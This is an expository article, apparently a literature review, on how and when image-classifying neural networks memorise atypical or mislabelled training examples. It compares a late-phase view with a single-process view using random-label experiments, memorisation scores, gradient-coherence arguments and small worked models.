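# Late memorisation of atypical training examples in neural networks

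## What it means for a network to memorise an unusual example

Neural networks trained to recognise images tend to get the ordinary pictures in their training data right first. They get rare, odd and wrongly labelled pictures right later, and for many of these they seem to learn the label of the individual picture rather than a general rule. Researchers call this memorisation. They disagree about whether it is a separate stage of training or the slow end of ordinary learning, partly because they use the word to mean different things.

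### How an image classifier learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. In an image classifier, the input is the pixels of a picture and the output is a probability for each label on a fixed list. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the subject with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 photographs and hold back the other 10,000 as a test set.

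The loss measures how bad a prediction is. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% for a picture recorded as a frog, the loss on that picture is about 0.11; at 10% it is about 2.3. The training loss is the average over all N training images:

L(w) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)]

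The symbol w stands for all the weights together, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … are the losses on single images. Gradient descent lowers their average, L(w), in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which L rises as that weight increases. Each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − α∇L(w), where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Since L is an average, its gradient is the average of the gradients for the single images. Every image therefore affects each step, and how far the step lowers the loss on any one image depends on how many other images have gradients in a similar direction.

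Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient at each step from a small random batch of images, because using all 50,000 every time would be slow. With batches of 128 images, the network takes 391 steps to train on every image once, which is called an epoch. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, after every epoch. They then measured how well a new output layer on top of each frozen copy could learn arbitrary labels for the training images.

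Training accuracy is the share of training images for which the network's most probable label matches the recorded one. Test accuracy is the same share for held-back images, and is used to estimate generalisation, which is correct prediction on examples outside the training set. A network overfits, in the usual sense, when its training accuracy keeps rising while its test accuracy stalls or falls.

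### Random labels

The conventional explanation for good test accuracy was that something kept the network from memorising, perhaps an inflexible design or regularisation (added constraints that discourage complicated fits). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual training settings, but replaced every training label with a random one so that the labels no longer depended on the images.

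A small version of Inception, a network design, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same design also reached 100% on the training set, but 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Networks could also fit images of pure noise.

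The two small Inception networks have the same size, design and perfect training accuracy, so none of these can explain why one generalises and the other does not. Classical learning theory limits the difference between training and test error by the capacity of the model class, roughly its flexibility in fitting any possible data. If a class of networks can fit any labelling of the training images, that limit is too loose to guarantee anything. The puzzle is still open a decade later. Newer accounts attribute generalisation to training that tends to find simple solutions among those that fit perfectly, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these accounts lack a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to generalisation.

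The finding that standard networks can memorise an entire dataset raised the questions of how much of an ordinary dataset they do memorise, which pictures, and when. It also gave researchers a way to study memorisation. A network cannot infer a random label from anything else, so it can fit the label only by memorising it. Experimenters can therefore randomise a known fraction of the labels and watch when the network fits them. Much of the evidence on late memorisation comes from these planted errors, which may not behave like the unusual examples in real data.

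Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied purely memorising networks by training 20 of them from different random starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both. Attri and Guth also counted how many times each image must be presented before training accuracy reaches 95%. As the training set grows, this count falls, then levels off at about 10 with true labels and about 35 with random ones. The fall is odd with random labels, because a network that stored each image separately should need the same number of presentations whatever the size of the training set. Attri and Guth do not know the mechanism behind it.

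### Atypical, mislabelled and merely difficult

An atypical example is a training example with few or no similar examples of the same label in the training set. Its label may still be correct. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) gives the example of images taken from an unusual vantage point, which are rare but valid members of their class. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) created rare examples from the image dataset CIFAR-100. They used its 20 broad classes, each made of five narrower ones, and removed images unequally from the narrower classes, so that the largest kept 500 images and the smallest 32. Even 32 is more than a few similar examples, so being atypical is a matter of degree.

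A mislabelled example is a training example whose recorded label is wrong, either by accident or because an experimenter changed it. Accidental errors are common enough to matter. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) identifies 150 images, out of 10,000 from ImageNet, for which no human annotator accepted the recorded label.

Some images are hard for a network to learn even though they are neither mislabelled nor rare. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two skin images that both show a nevus, an ordinary mole. One is wrongly labelled "melanoma". The other is labelled correctly but is still so hard for the network to learn that its uncertainty during training does not reliably distinguish the two. The correctly labelled mole need not be rare, since a training set may hold thousands of moles, some of which look a lot like melanomas.

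Many mislabelled examples are also atypical. A picture of a frog labelled as a ship usually has no similar neighbours labelled as ships, so it is atypical by the definition above. The exception is systematic error, where annotators mislabel a whole group of similar pictures in the same way. Plenty of atypical pictures are labelled correctly, but whether an isolated example is unusual or mislabelled, its label can't be predicted from the rest of the training set.

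### The memorisation score

That common property is what Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned into the first formal definition of label memorisation. For a training image i, it reads:

mem(i) = P(correct on i when i is in the training set) − P(correct on i when i is left out)

"Correct" here means that the network predicts the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs, because random starting weights and random batches produce a somewhat different network each time.

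Suppose the image is a bobsled photographed from directly above. Of 100 networks trained with it, 95 label it "bobsled". Of another 100 trained on the same data without it, 25 do. The score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. A quarter of the networks trained without the image could work out its label from other bobsleds, so the score does not count that share as memorisation. The table compares this image with three others, and all the figures are invented.

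| Training image | Correct when included | Correct when left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Mole that resembles a melanoma | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Bobsled from above | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Frog recorded as a ship | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Large networks end up fitting nearly every training image, so an image's memorisation score mostly reflects how predictable its label is from the rest of the data. A merely difficult image can therefore get a middling score, and a high score can belong to either a valid rarity or a mistake. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found this mixture when they estimated scores by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. In the ImageNet class "bobsled", the CIFAR-100 class "bee" and several classes of handwritten digits, images with scores near 0 were clearly typical,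 and images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. The cut-off for calling an image memorised is a convention. Feldman suggests 0.5, while Feldman and Zhang used 0.25 to pick out images for closer study.

Feldman notes that the average memorisation score over a training set equals, in expectation, the difference between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% accuracy on the training set and 76% on the test set thus has an average score of about 0.24. This doesn't mean that memorisation and overfitting are the same. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) distinguish them in the survey *SoK*, partly because the accuracy gap is a single number for the whole network and doesn't show which images it memorised, and partly because memorising some images may help with new ones.

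The score compares two finished training procedures, so it doesn't show when memorisation happened. A claim about *late* memorisation needs further evidence, such as the same comparison at a series of checkpoints. Many studies instead use the epoch at which the network first gets an image right, which is easier to record but doesn't measure memorisation. A network that first gets a difficult image right at epoch 60 might have done so at epoch 60 without ever training on that image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, criticise much of the literature for using "memorisation" as another word for "learning" or "fitting", and a good part of the work on timing does the same.

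### Copying, and tracing a prediction to its causes

A generative model, which produces new images, is also said to memorise when it reproduces a picture from its training set. This can require more detail than memorising a label, for which a classifier may retain only enough to link one picture to one word. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) counts a generated image as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

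A photograph can be memorised in one sense but not the other. If a training set contains two near-identical versions of it, each has a low memorisation score, because a network trained without one can still learn the label from the other. Yet earlier studies found that generative models reproduce duplicated images especially early. The one-third rule would miss such a copy, because the two nearest training images would be about equally close to it. Even without duplicates, generative models can memorise examples in the opposite order to classifiers. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models, which generate samples by removing noise step by step, first copied the training samples made of common parts.

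Researchers use attribution to find out what a network has memorised. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) surveys several forms, including training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affected a given prediction or loss, and pixel attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input image affected a prediction. The memorisation score is a form of training-data attribution. It is the effect of a training example on the network's prediction for that same example, which is called self-influence.

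### Separate in time, or separate in function

A phase is a stretch of training that differs in kind from the stretches around it, with an identifiable boundary. If a network fits atypical images at epoch 80 in the same way it fitted ordinary ones at epoch 5, it learns the atypical images late but not in a separate phase. The boundary need not be sharp. Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, locate theirs by tracking how closely the gradients of different batches align, and the changes they observe spread over a range of epochs.

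Memorisation could happen at a separate time in training without being a separate function, or the reverse. A separate function is one that a researcher could remove while leaving the rest of the network's ability intact. A network might start memorising only halfway through training but store what it memorises in the same weights that recognise ordinary frogs, so nobody could remove it without damage. Memorisation might also run from the first epoch in weights that do little else, in which case a researcher could remove much of it even though it had no distinct phase. Attempts to suppress memorisation have had mixed results so far. Becker and colleagues saw test accuracy rise in one setting and fall in another.

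Three views compete over these questions.

- The late-phase view is that memorisation is a separate phase which begins after the network has learned general features, a picture that Feng and Tu draw from training with mislabelled images and that *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) supports with its account of early learning followed by memorisation.
- The single-process view is that the network learns all examples at once by one process, which is slower for atypical ones because, as Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposes, the gradients of similar examples reinforce each other and an isolated example has to pull alone.
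- The interdependence view is that memorising and generalising rely on each other and have no fixed order; Feldman argues for the reliance, and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) provides evidence against a fixed order, with networks on arithmetic tasks that fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones in the first epochs.

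## The view that memorisation is a separate late phase

According to the late-phase view, networks fit atypical images last, in a phase of training that differs in kind from earlier learning. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) state this view explicitly, dividing training into a phase of general learning, a phase in which the network memorises "mislabeled and/or atypical examples", and a phase after it has fitted everything. Most of the evidence comes from examples that researchers deliberately mislabelled.

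### Real images against noise

Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can fit random labels, which left open whether they fit real data in the same way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, reasoned that examples should all be about equally hard to fit if a network stores them one by one, but that some should be much easier than others if it uses shared patterns. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When they replaced the images with random pixel values, the error rates of the examples differed by no more than chance would produce. The error rates for real images with random labels differed slightly more than that, so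 the network seems to have learned some shared patterns even there.

They also measured how strongly the later loss depended on the pixels of each earlier training example, an early form of training-data attribution. On real data a few examples had a large effect, and on random data nearly all of them did. The experiment was tiny, using a network with two layers of 16 units and 1,000 shrunken images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

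The evidence about the order of learning comes from training sets that mix real and random labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Meanwhile, the function the network computed became more complicated, as measured by the critical sample ratio. This is the share of images whose predicted label can be changed by altering each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The ratio rose steeply as the network moved from fitting real labels to fitting random ones, presumably because isolating single images takes many extra boundaries.

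Another result suggests that memorisation can be separated from generalisation. Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units at each training step, made it much harder for networks to fit random labels but only slightly reduced accuracy on real data. However, this result compares different networks trained on different datasets, so it shows that dropout hinders one task more than the other, not that a single network has a memorising part and a generalising part.

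### True classes before wrong labels

A network's predictions for mislabelled images before it fits the wrong labels are more informative. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* describes a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. An image of a frog might be labelled "ship", for example. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, although the loss rewarded only the wrong label. Later it switched to the wrong labels. Slow learning alone does not explain this change, because the network had first predicted the correct class.

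Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-100 in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They randomly permuted half of the training labels. "Unpermuted" examples kept their correct labels, and "permuted" examples had random ones. "Restored" examples were the permuted images scored against their true labels, which the network never saw in training. Accuracy on the restored examples rose at first and fell once accuracy on the permuted examples began to rise. The network took many epochs to start fitting the permuted labels but then fitted them quickly, as one would expect if memorisation were a separate late phase.

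Why would a network switch? The early-learning paper proves that the same thing happens in a classifier with no hidden layers at all. The data form two clusters in a space of many dimensions, centred on +v and −v, and some of the labels are random. For class c, the gradient is

∇L_c = (1/n) × [x₁(p₁ − y₁) + x₂(p₂ − y₂) + … + x_n(p_n − y_n)]

Here xᵢ is an example, pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and yᵢ is 1 if the recorded label is c and 0 otherwise. At first every pᵢ is close to one half, so the brackets are all about the same size. Correctly labelled examples are the majority, so they set the direction, and the classifier learns to separate the clusters along v. As it succeeds, the brackets for correctly labelled examples shrink towards zero, while those for mislabelled examples grow.

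Suppose the classifier assigns 95% probability to the true class of every example. A correctly labelled example then has a bracket of size 0.05, and a mislabelled one 0.95. Even with four correct labels for each wrong one, the correct ones add up to only 0.2, compared with 0.95 for the wrong one. The gradient then points mostly in directions other than v, and if the data have enough dimensions, the classifier can use these directions to fit every wrong label. The theorem requires tight clusters and nearly as many dimensions as examples.

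This proof gives the view a clear mechanism, but it also weakens the inference from the experiments that a visible switch in a network's predictions requires a switch in how it learns. The update rule in the proof is the same at every step, and the classifier has no separate machinery for memorising.

### Gradients that cancel, then agree

Feng and Tu tried to measure where one phase ends and the next begins. At one moment in training, they took many random batches and calculated the gradient of each. Their alignment measure, R, is the average cosine of the angle between two batch gradients. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. They measure the strength of the gradients by their average squared length, which they call activity. "Directed" activity is the squared length of the average gradient, in which differences between the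 batches cancel out.

On MNIST with correct labels, they found two phases. In the first, activity was high and R was clearly positive, so the weights moved fast in a consistent direction. In the second, activity was low and R was close to zero. The weights wandered, and the loss fell only slowly. Training error reached zero during the transition between the two. These measurements showed no separate period for unusual digits.

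With wrong labels in the data, they calculated two average gradients, g_c for the correctly labelled examples and g_w for the mislabelled ones. If ρ is the mislabelled share, the overall gradient is

g = (1 − ρ)g_c + ρg_w

They then compared the strength of the two parts and the cosine of the angle between them. The epochs in the table come from a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 400 images of each digit.

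| Phase | Epochs | Strength of the two parts | Cosine between them | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–10 | Correct labels much stronger | Negative | Test error falls quickly; error on wrong labels rises slightly |
| II | 10–70 | About equal | Close to −1 | All roughly flat |
| III | 70–200 | About equal | Positive | Both training errors fall to zero; test error rises |
| IV | After 200 | About equal, both declining | Negative | Training error stays at zero; test error stays high |

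Phase I ends when the wrong-label part of the gradient has grown as strong as the correct-label part. With 40% of labels wrong, for instance, a mean gradient of length 1.0 from the correct labels cancels an opposing one of length 1.5 from the wrong labels, since 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.4 × 1.5. Training then makes almost no net progress on either group, which produces the long plateau of phase II. Phase III begins when the cosine between the two gradients turns positive, meaning the weights have reached a region where a single direction lowers both losses. It ends when the network has fitted every label.

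The phases also responded differently to the amount of noise, ρ. The epoch with the lowest test error barely depended on ρ, whereas the time needed to fit all the training data grew with it. During phase II, the losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled images formed two well-separated groups, so Feng and Tu discarded the high-loss images and trained on the rest. Even with 80% of labels wrong, this closed more than half the gap in test accuracy between training on all the data and training on the correctly labelled images alone.

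This is the closest thing here to a phase in the strict sense, because a measured quantity changes sign at one of the boundaries. The networks were small, although Feng and Tu report similar results on CIFAR-10.

### Late layers as well as late epochs

If memorisation is a separate phase, it might also be concentrated in particular layers. Stephenson and colleagues examined each layer of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, after training it on CIFAR-100 images, some of which had random labels. They calculated each layer's manifold capacity, which roughly measures how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes using that layer's outputs. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, capacity for the true classes rose with depth, even for the images given random labels in training. Capacity for the random labels stayed near its theoretical minimum in every layer.

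By the end of training, the later layers had grouped these images by their random labels and mixed up their true classes again. The early layers had hardly changed, and the transition from unchanged to changed layers was abrupt. Stephenson and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that gradients in the early layers were too weak to change them.

They then tried to undo the damage by taking the network after 1,000 epochs and replacing only one layer's weights with that layer's weights from an earlier checkpoint. Rewinding the last convolutional layer, which applies small filters across the image, gave a network more than 90% as accurate on test images as the best network from early stopping (ending training when held-out accuracy peaks), even though three later layers kept their final weights. When they rewound early layers instead, later checkpoints brought performance closer to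 that of the final network, but none exceeded it.

The rewinding result is strong evidence that much of the harm from memorising random labels in this network happened late and in a small part of it. The same may not be true of memorisation in general. Sharon and Dar describe later work by Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), who traced memorised examples to small sets of neurons scattered across the layers.

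Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the permuted examples have little effect at first. They split the gradient into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. Near the random starting weights, the network gives every class about the same probability, and the label-independent part nearly vanishes. The label-dependent part adds up when examples of one class produce similar activations. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so in a large dataset the contributions of the permuted examples largely cancel. Stephenson and colleagues call this consistent with Chatterjee's coherent gradients, the main idea behind the single-process view.

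### When noise overtakes signal

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses both stages mathematically in a two-layer convolutional network. Each artificial image has two patches. The first holds a signal, which is the vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The second patch holds random noise, ξᵢ, which differs from image to image and is unrelated to the class. Fewer than half of the labels are flipped.

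The proof splits the weights of each neuron into their random starting values, a multiple of μ and a multiple of each ξᵢ. The signal coefficient, γ, records how much the neuron has learned of the shared signal. The noise coefficient, ρᵢ (unrelated to the ρ above), records how much it has learned of image i's private noise. Averaged over neurons, and up to a small error, the network's output in favour of the recorded label is

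- γ + ρᵢ for a correctly labelled image
- ρᵢ − γ for a mislabelled image

A positive value means the network predicts the recorded label. The network therefore fits a wrong label exactly when what it has learned of that image's noise outweighs what it has learned of the signal.

Early on, γ grows faster than the noise coefficients ρᵢ, because all the correctly labelled images contribute to it. At the end of the first stage, γ is larger than every ρᵢ, and the network predicts the true class of every image, including the mislabelled ones. After that, the correctly labelled images have small losses and add little to γ, while the mislabelled images push it down. The noise coefficient of a mislabelled image keeps growing, since only that image contributes to it. By the time the training loss approaches zero, ρᵢ has overtaken γ for a fixed share of the mislabelled images. Test error is then at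 least half the smaller of the two flipping rates.

A simulation with 100 images and 10% of labels flipped showed this crossover, but without flipped labels the signal stayed ahead throughout. On real photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on the wrong labels dropped and then rose to 100%.

Two details limit the theorem's support for the late-phase view. Its test images contain noise patches reused from the training images, with fresh noise added, so the rise in test error partly depends on test images that resemble memorised ones. More importantly, memorisation in this model begins at the start of training, when the noise coefficients start to grow. By the end of the first stage, they are of the same order of magnitude as the signal coefficients, and the boundary between the stages is the point where memorisation begins to dominate.

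### One way to learn, many ways to memorise

If memorising differs in kind from learning, the two should produce different results. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019), an early gradient-based comparison, concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". Attri and Guth found stronger evidence for this. Their networks increasingly disagreed on unseen images when memorising random labels, but not when learning true ones. In a third condition, they replaced the photographs with random pixels, and the networks disagreed even more on unseen inputs. When a network was trained on random labels, its prediction for a given test image depended on its random starting weights, and all ten classes were equally likely.

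Their results on speed are harder to place. For a training set of n images, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy was close to

t₉₅ = a + b/n

The constant a is the level at which the epoch count flattens out. It was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The constant b was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000. With b set to 75,000, the formula gives about 34 epochs for 3,125 images with true labels and about 12 for 50,000. For random labels, it gives about 59 and 36 epochs respectively.

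The different values of a support the late-phase view, since a random label needs more than three times as many presentations as a true one even in a very large dataset. The shared value of b complicates that view. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations, which one could read as a fixed start-up period, roughly 700 training steps at Attri and Guth's batch size of 108, followed by a constant number of presentations per image. Learning and memorising would then share the start-up period and differ only in the rate afterwards. Attri and Guth do not propose this reading. They call the formula a description of their data, and each data point comes from a single run.

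Attri and Guth's result also conflicts with that of Arpit and colleagues, who found that noisy data took more epochs to fit as the dataset grew. Arpit and colleagues used different networks and waited for 100% training accuracy. A network near its storage limit would probably slow down as the dataset grows, which may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this. In any case, Attri and Guth compared networks that only learned with networks that only memorised. No network switched between the two, so the experiment supports a difference in kind but doesn't show a change over time.

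### Blurred boundaries and exceptions

A phase needs an identifiable boundary, and researchers have often had to mark it by hand. Sharon and Dar trained networks for up to 4,000 epochs and compared each layer's outputs at many pairs of epochs. A phase should appear as a block of epochs with similar outputs, separated from the next block by a fairly quick change. They found such blocks, but not in every layer. The blocks were clearer in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, than in convolutional networks. They were also clearer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Sharon and Dar marked the start of memorisation by hand because no single mathematical condition identified it in all the experiments.

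Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, defined the memorisation phase in advance as the period from the epoch when the network predicts 10% of the planted wrong labels to the epoch when it predicts 90% of them. This makes runs comparable, but any curve that rises from near zero to near 100% has such a period, even if it rises gradually, so the definition can't show a qualitative change in how the network learns.

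Even the usual order, in which networks learn general patterns before they memorise, sometimes fails. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise? (2026)* trained networks on 7,000 pictures of cats and dogs, a fifth of them with random labels. At the two larger network sizes, the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted all the random labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found that wrong labels were fitted first on MNIST as well as in arithmetic, when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch. It attributes this to wrong labels, which can produce a larger gradient per example at the start. The usual order therefore seems to depend on the training method and the size of the network.

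### Planted errors and natural rarity

A more basic objection is that deliberately mislabelled images may be a poor substitute for rare ones. Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as what networks do when they train on noise, and Stephenson and colleagues adopt this definition. The definition suits the experiments, but it assumes that networks treat unusual images the way they treat randomly labelled ones.

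The plateau that Feng and Tu found may not occur for rare but correctly labelled images, because it depends on two groups of gradients in direct opposition. A frog labelled "ship" usually looks like an ordinary frog, so thousands of correctly labelled frogs push the network towards answering "frog". A bobsled photographed from above has the right label but few similar images in the training set, so its gradient need not oppose those of other examples.

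The same difference appears in the formula from the two-stage theory. The network fits a mislabelled image late because ρᵢ has to exceed γ. If a correctly labelled image had none of the usual signal, there would be no γ to exceed, and the network could fit the image as soon as ρᵢ was large enough by itself. The theorem assumes that every image carries the full signal, so it doesn't cover this case, but the formula suggests that the network would fit such an image later than ordinary ones and earlier than mislabelled ones.

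Planted errors also contain patterns. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST digit a randomly chosen wrong label, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had learned a general rule of avoiding the true class. Real annotators make errors that depend on the image, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog, and the two-stage theory does not cover these.

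Many of these experiments also mislabel between 20% and 50% of the training set, whereas annotators rejected the recorded label outright for only 1.5% of the ImageNet pictures mentioned earlier. Without deliberately added errors, Feng and Tu found no memorisation phase, and the signal in the two-stage simulation stayed ahead throughout. Sharon and Dar did see a phase of fitting atypical images in some networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels, most clearly in vision transformers, but they placed the boundary marking its start by hand.

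## The view that there is one process running at different speeds

On the single-process view, networks finish fitting atypical examples late because they make slow progress on them from the first training step, not because fitting them takes a separate phase.

### Gradients that add up

Chatterjee explained the difference in speed with a thought experiment about two training examples, a and b. Suppose the network can improve its prediction for a in two equally good ways, by changing one set of weights or another, and likewise for b. One of these ways helps both examples, and the other helps only one. The gradients then add up to

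g = g_a + g_b = g_a1 + 2g_ab + g_b1

where g_ab is the shared part and g_a1 and g_b1 are the private parts. The shared part counts twice, so the weights that help both examples change faster. With 1,000 similar examples it would count 1,000 times, while an example that had nothing in common with the rest would still count once.

Chatterjee calls gradients coherent when they reinforce each other in this way. A small step with learning rate α lowers the total loss by about α‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the summed gradient. For m gradients of equal length, ‖g‖² is m² times the squared length of one gradient if they all point in the same direction, and m times if they are all at right angles to each other. With 1,000 examples, the loss therefore falls 1,000 times faster when the gradients point in the same direction.

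*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) shows what this means for memorisation, using a small linear model with four training examples. One input feature predicts the answer for all four, and each example also has a private feature of its own. The gradient for the shared feature is always four times as large as the gradient for a private one, so when the model fits the data, the shared weight is 0.8 and each private weight is 0.2. A fifth of each training prediction therefore depends on memorising that example, and on a new example the model gives only 80% of the right answer. The model memorises from the first step of training, always in the same proportion to what it generalises.

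Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST by randomly permuting between 25% and 100% of the labels. The network learned the digits with unchanged labels about as fast as it did without noise, and the others about as fast as it did when all the labels were permuted. Chatterjee also estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in loss at each step. With 25% or 50% noise, the unchanged digits contributed more at first, and the others overtook them after a few steps. The shrinking gradients of fitted examples are enough to explain this crossover, even though it looks like a switch between two phases. With 75% noise there was no crossover, probably because there were so many noisy digits.

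Chatterjee and Zielinski used ImageNet to test another possible explanation of these results, that some images are harder whatever else is in the training set. They built two training sets of 500,000 images each, one from images that a standard 50-layer network reliably learned early and one from images it learned late. Gradients were more coherent in the early set. They then trained networks on a single image at a time, and the early images took no fewer steps than the late ones, within statistical error. An image seems to be slow to learn because of how it relates to the other images, as the coherence account predicts.

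They also changed how gradients are combined, taking the median of the gradients from three small batches for each weight instead of the average. The median discards a large gradient that appears in only one batch. When they replaced half of the ImageNet images with random noise, training with the median fitted the real images but not the noise, whereas averaging fitted both. On unaltered ImageNet, training with the median still came close to 100% training accuracy. The gradients of rare but real images presumably agree at least partly with those of other images, whereas the gradients of pure noise do not.

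### One rule, two kinds of curve

An invented case shows how much this mechanism can explain. Suppose that 99 of 100 training examples are identical and one is atypical, so their shares of the data are p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. The two kinds of example have orthogonal input directions (at right angles), so learning one has no effect on the other. The correct output is 1 for both.

In a one-layer linear model, each direction has a single weight w, which starts at zero. With the loss ½p(1 − w)² for each direction, gradient descent in very small steps gives

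dw/dt = p(1 − w), so the error is 1 − w = exp(−pt)

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The error on the typical examples reaches 1% at t ≈ 4.7, and the error on the atypical example reaches 1% at t ≈ 461, though both fall from the first step. If an output above 0.5 counts as correct, accuracy jumps from 0 to 99% at t ≈ 0.7, stays there until t ≈ 69, and then rises to 100%. The accuracy curve has two stages even though the error on the atypical example falls throughout the plateau.

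Now give each direction its own path through two layers, with weights a and b. The learned strength is m = ab. If a and b start equal, each grows at the rate pm(1 − m) divided by its own size, which gives

dm/dt = 2pm(1 − m)

The extra factor m appears because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly while they are close to zero. The table compares the two models, with m starting at 0.0001.

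| | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples 90% learned | t ≈ 2.3 | t ≈ 5.8 |
| Atypical example at t = 100 | 63% learned | Under 0.1% learned |
| Atypical example 10% learned | t ≈ 11 | t ≈ 351 |
| Atypical example 90% learned | t ≈ 230 | t ≈ 570 |

In the two-layer model, the same equation applies at every moment to both kinds of example, and only p differs. The atypical example still stays near zero long after the network has learned the typical ones, and then rises, a pattern most people would call a late phase. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 220 units in both models, so the second layer adds a long wait without making the rise any faster. One rule can therefore produce gradual or phase-like learning, and we can't infer from the shape of a learning curve whether the rule has changed.

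Both versions of this example have published counterparts. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses the one-layer version with discrete steps, where the error remaining after t steps is proportional to (1 − αp)^t. The two-layer equation comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which solved it for linear networks and found that the S-shaped curves also approximated a nonlinear network's learning on the same task. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before the rise. Starting the invented model at 0.00000001 would delay the 10% point from t ≈ 351 to t ≈ 811 and leave the length of the rise unchanged.

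The invented case differs in one way from the one in Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, where the inputs are scaled so that every input direction is equally strong. With that scaling, a one-layer network learns all the associations at about the same time, and only a network with a second layer learns them in order. In the invented case, even a one-layer network learns in order, because the atypical input is rarer. Real networks differ from both cases because their examples share weights and can interfere with each other.

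### The speeds depend on the optimiser

If the update rule causes the delay, a different rule should change the delay. Sign descent, for example, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the one-layer model, it would learn typical and atypical examples at the same time.

Kunstner and colleagues found something close to this in real networks. They added about 10,000 new classes to MNIST, each with only five examples, by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam, which behaves somewhat like sign descent, made progress on both halves. But rarity alone wasn't enough to cause the delay. When all the examples are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast, because learning one example of a common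 class no longer helps the network fit the others.

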